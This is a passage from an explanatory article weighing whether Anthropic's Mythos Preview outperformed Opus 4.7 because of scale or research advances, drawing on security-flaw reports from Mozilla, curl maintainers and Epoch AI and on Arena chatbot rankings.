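Anthropic gives a different account. It interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, made without much help from AI. It gave external reviewers more details but says they are too sensitive to publish, so the public can't check the claim. Both accounts may be true, because a research advance could have made a much larger training run possible or more productive. Anthropic may also have made the advance too late to use it in Opus 4.7. If so, the comparison between the two models shows the effect of the new method as well as of size.

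Marcus thought much of the recent progress had probably come from tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from scaling. This may be true of progress over the whole year, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between these two models. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Anthropic ran both with the same surrounding software, and Mythos Preview failed about half as often. But training with such tools could have contributed to the gap.

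### What people outside Anthropic could see

Ordinary users could not notice the improvement in April, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Even the experts at these organisations gave different reports depending on what they asked it to do.

Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations reported 142 per cent more serious security flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The larger model may not explain all of this seemingly obvious gain, because Anthropic was also giving partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

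The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, saw much less of a gain. They had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was noticeably better than the earlier tools. A model can't find flaws that someone has already fixed, so the best-maintained software was a poor place to look for Mythos Preview's advantage.

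By contrast, the difference in the ability to write working attacks was large and didn't depend on how many flaws were left to find. That ability also helped make the model's warnings more reliable, because the model could check whether a suspected flaw was real by trying to exploit it.

People who use chatbots for everyday questions have seen less of a difference with the large models they can try. Claude Fable 5.2 belongs to a line also thought to be among Anthropic's biggest models, but voters in Arena's November rankings rated it about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 for text. GPT-6 Astra wasn't in the top ten for text. On Arena's longer tasks with tools, however, Fable 5.2 was clearly ahead of Opus 5.5. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Fable's compute and the compute figure for Astra is second-hand, so these rankings can't isolate the effect of scale.
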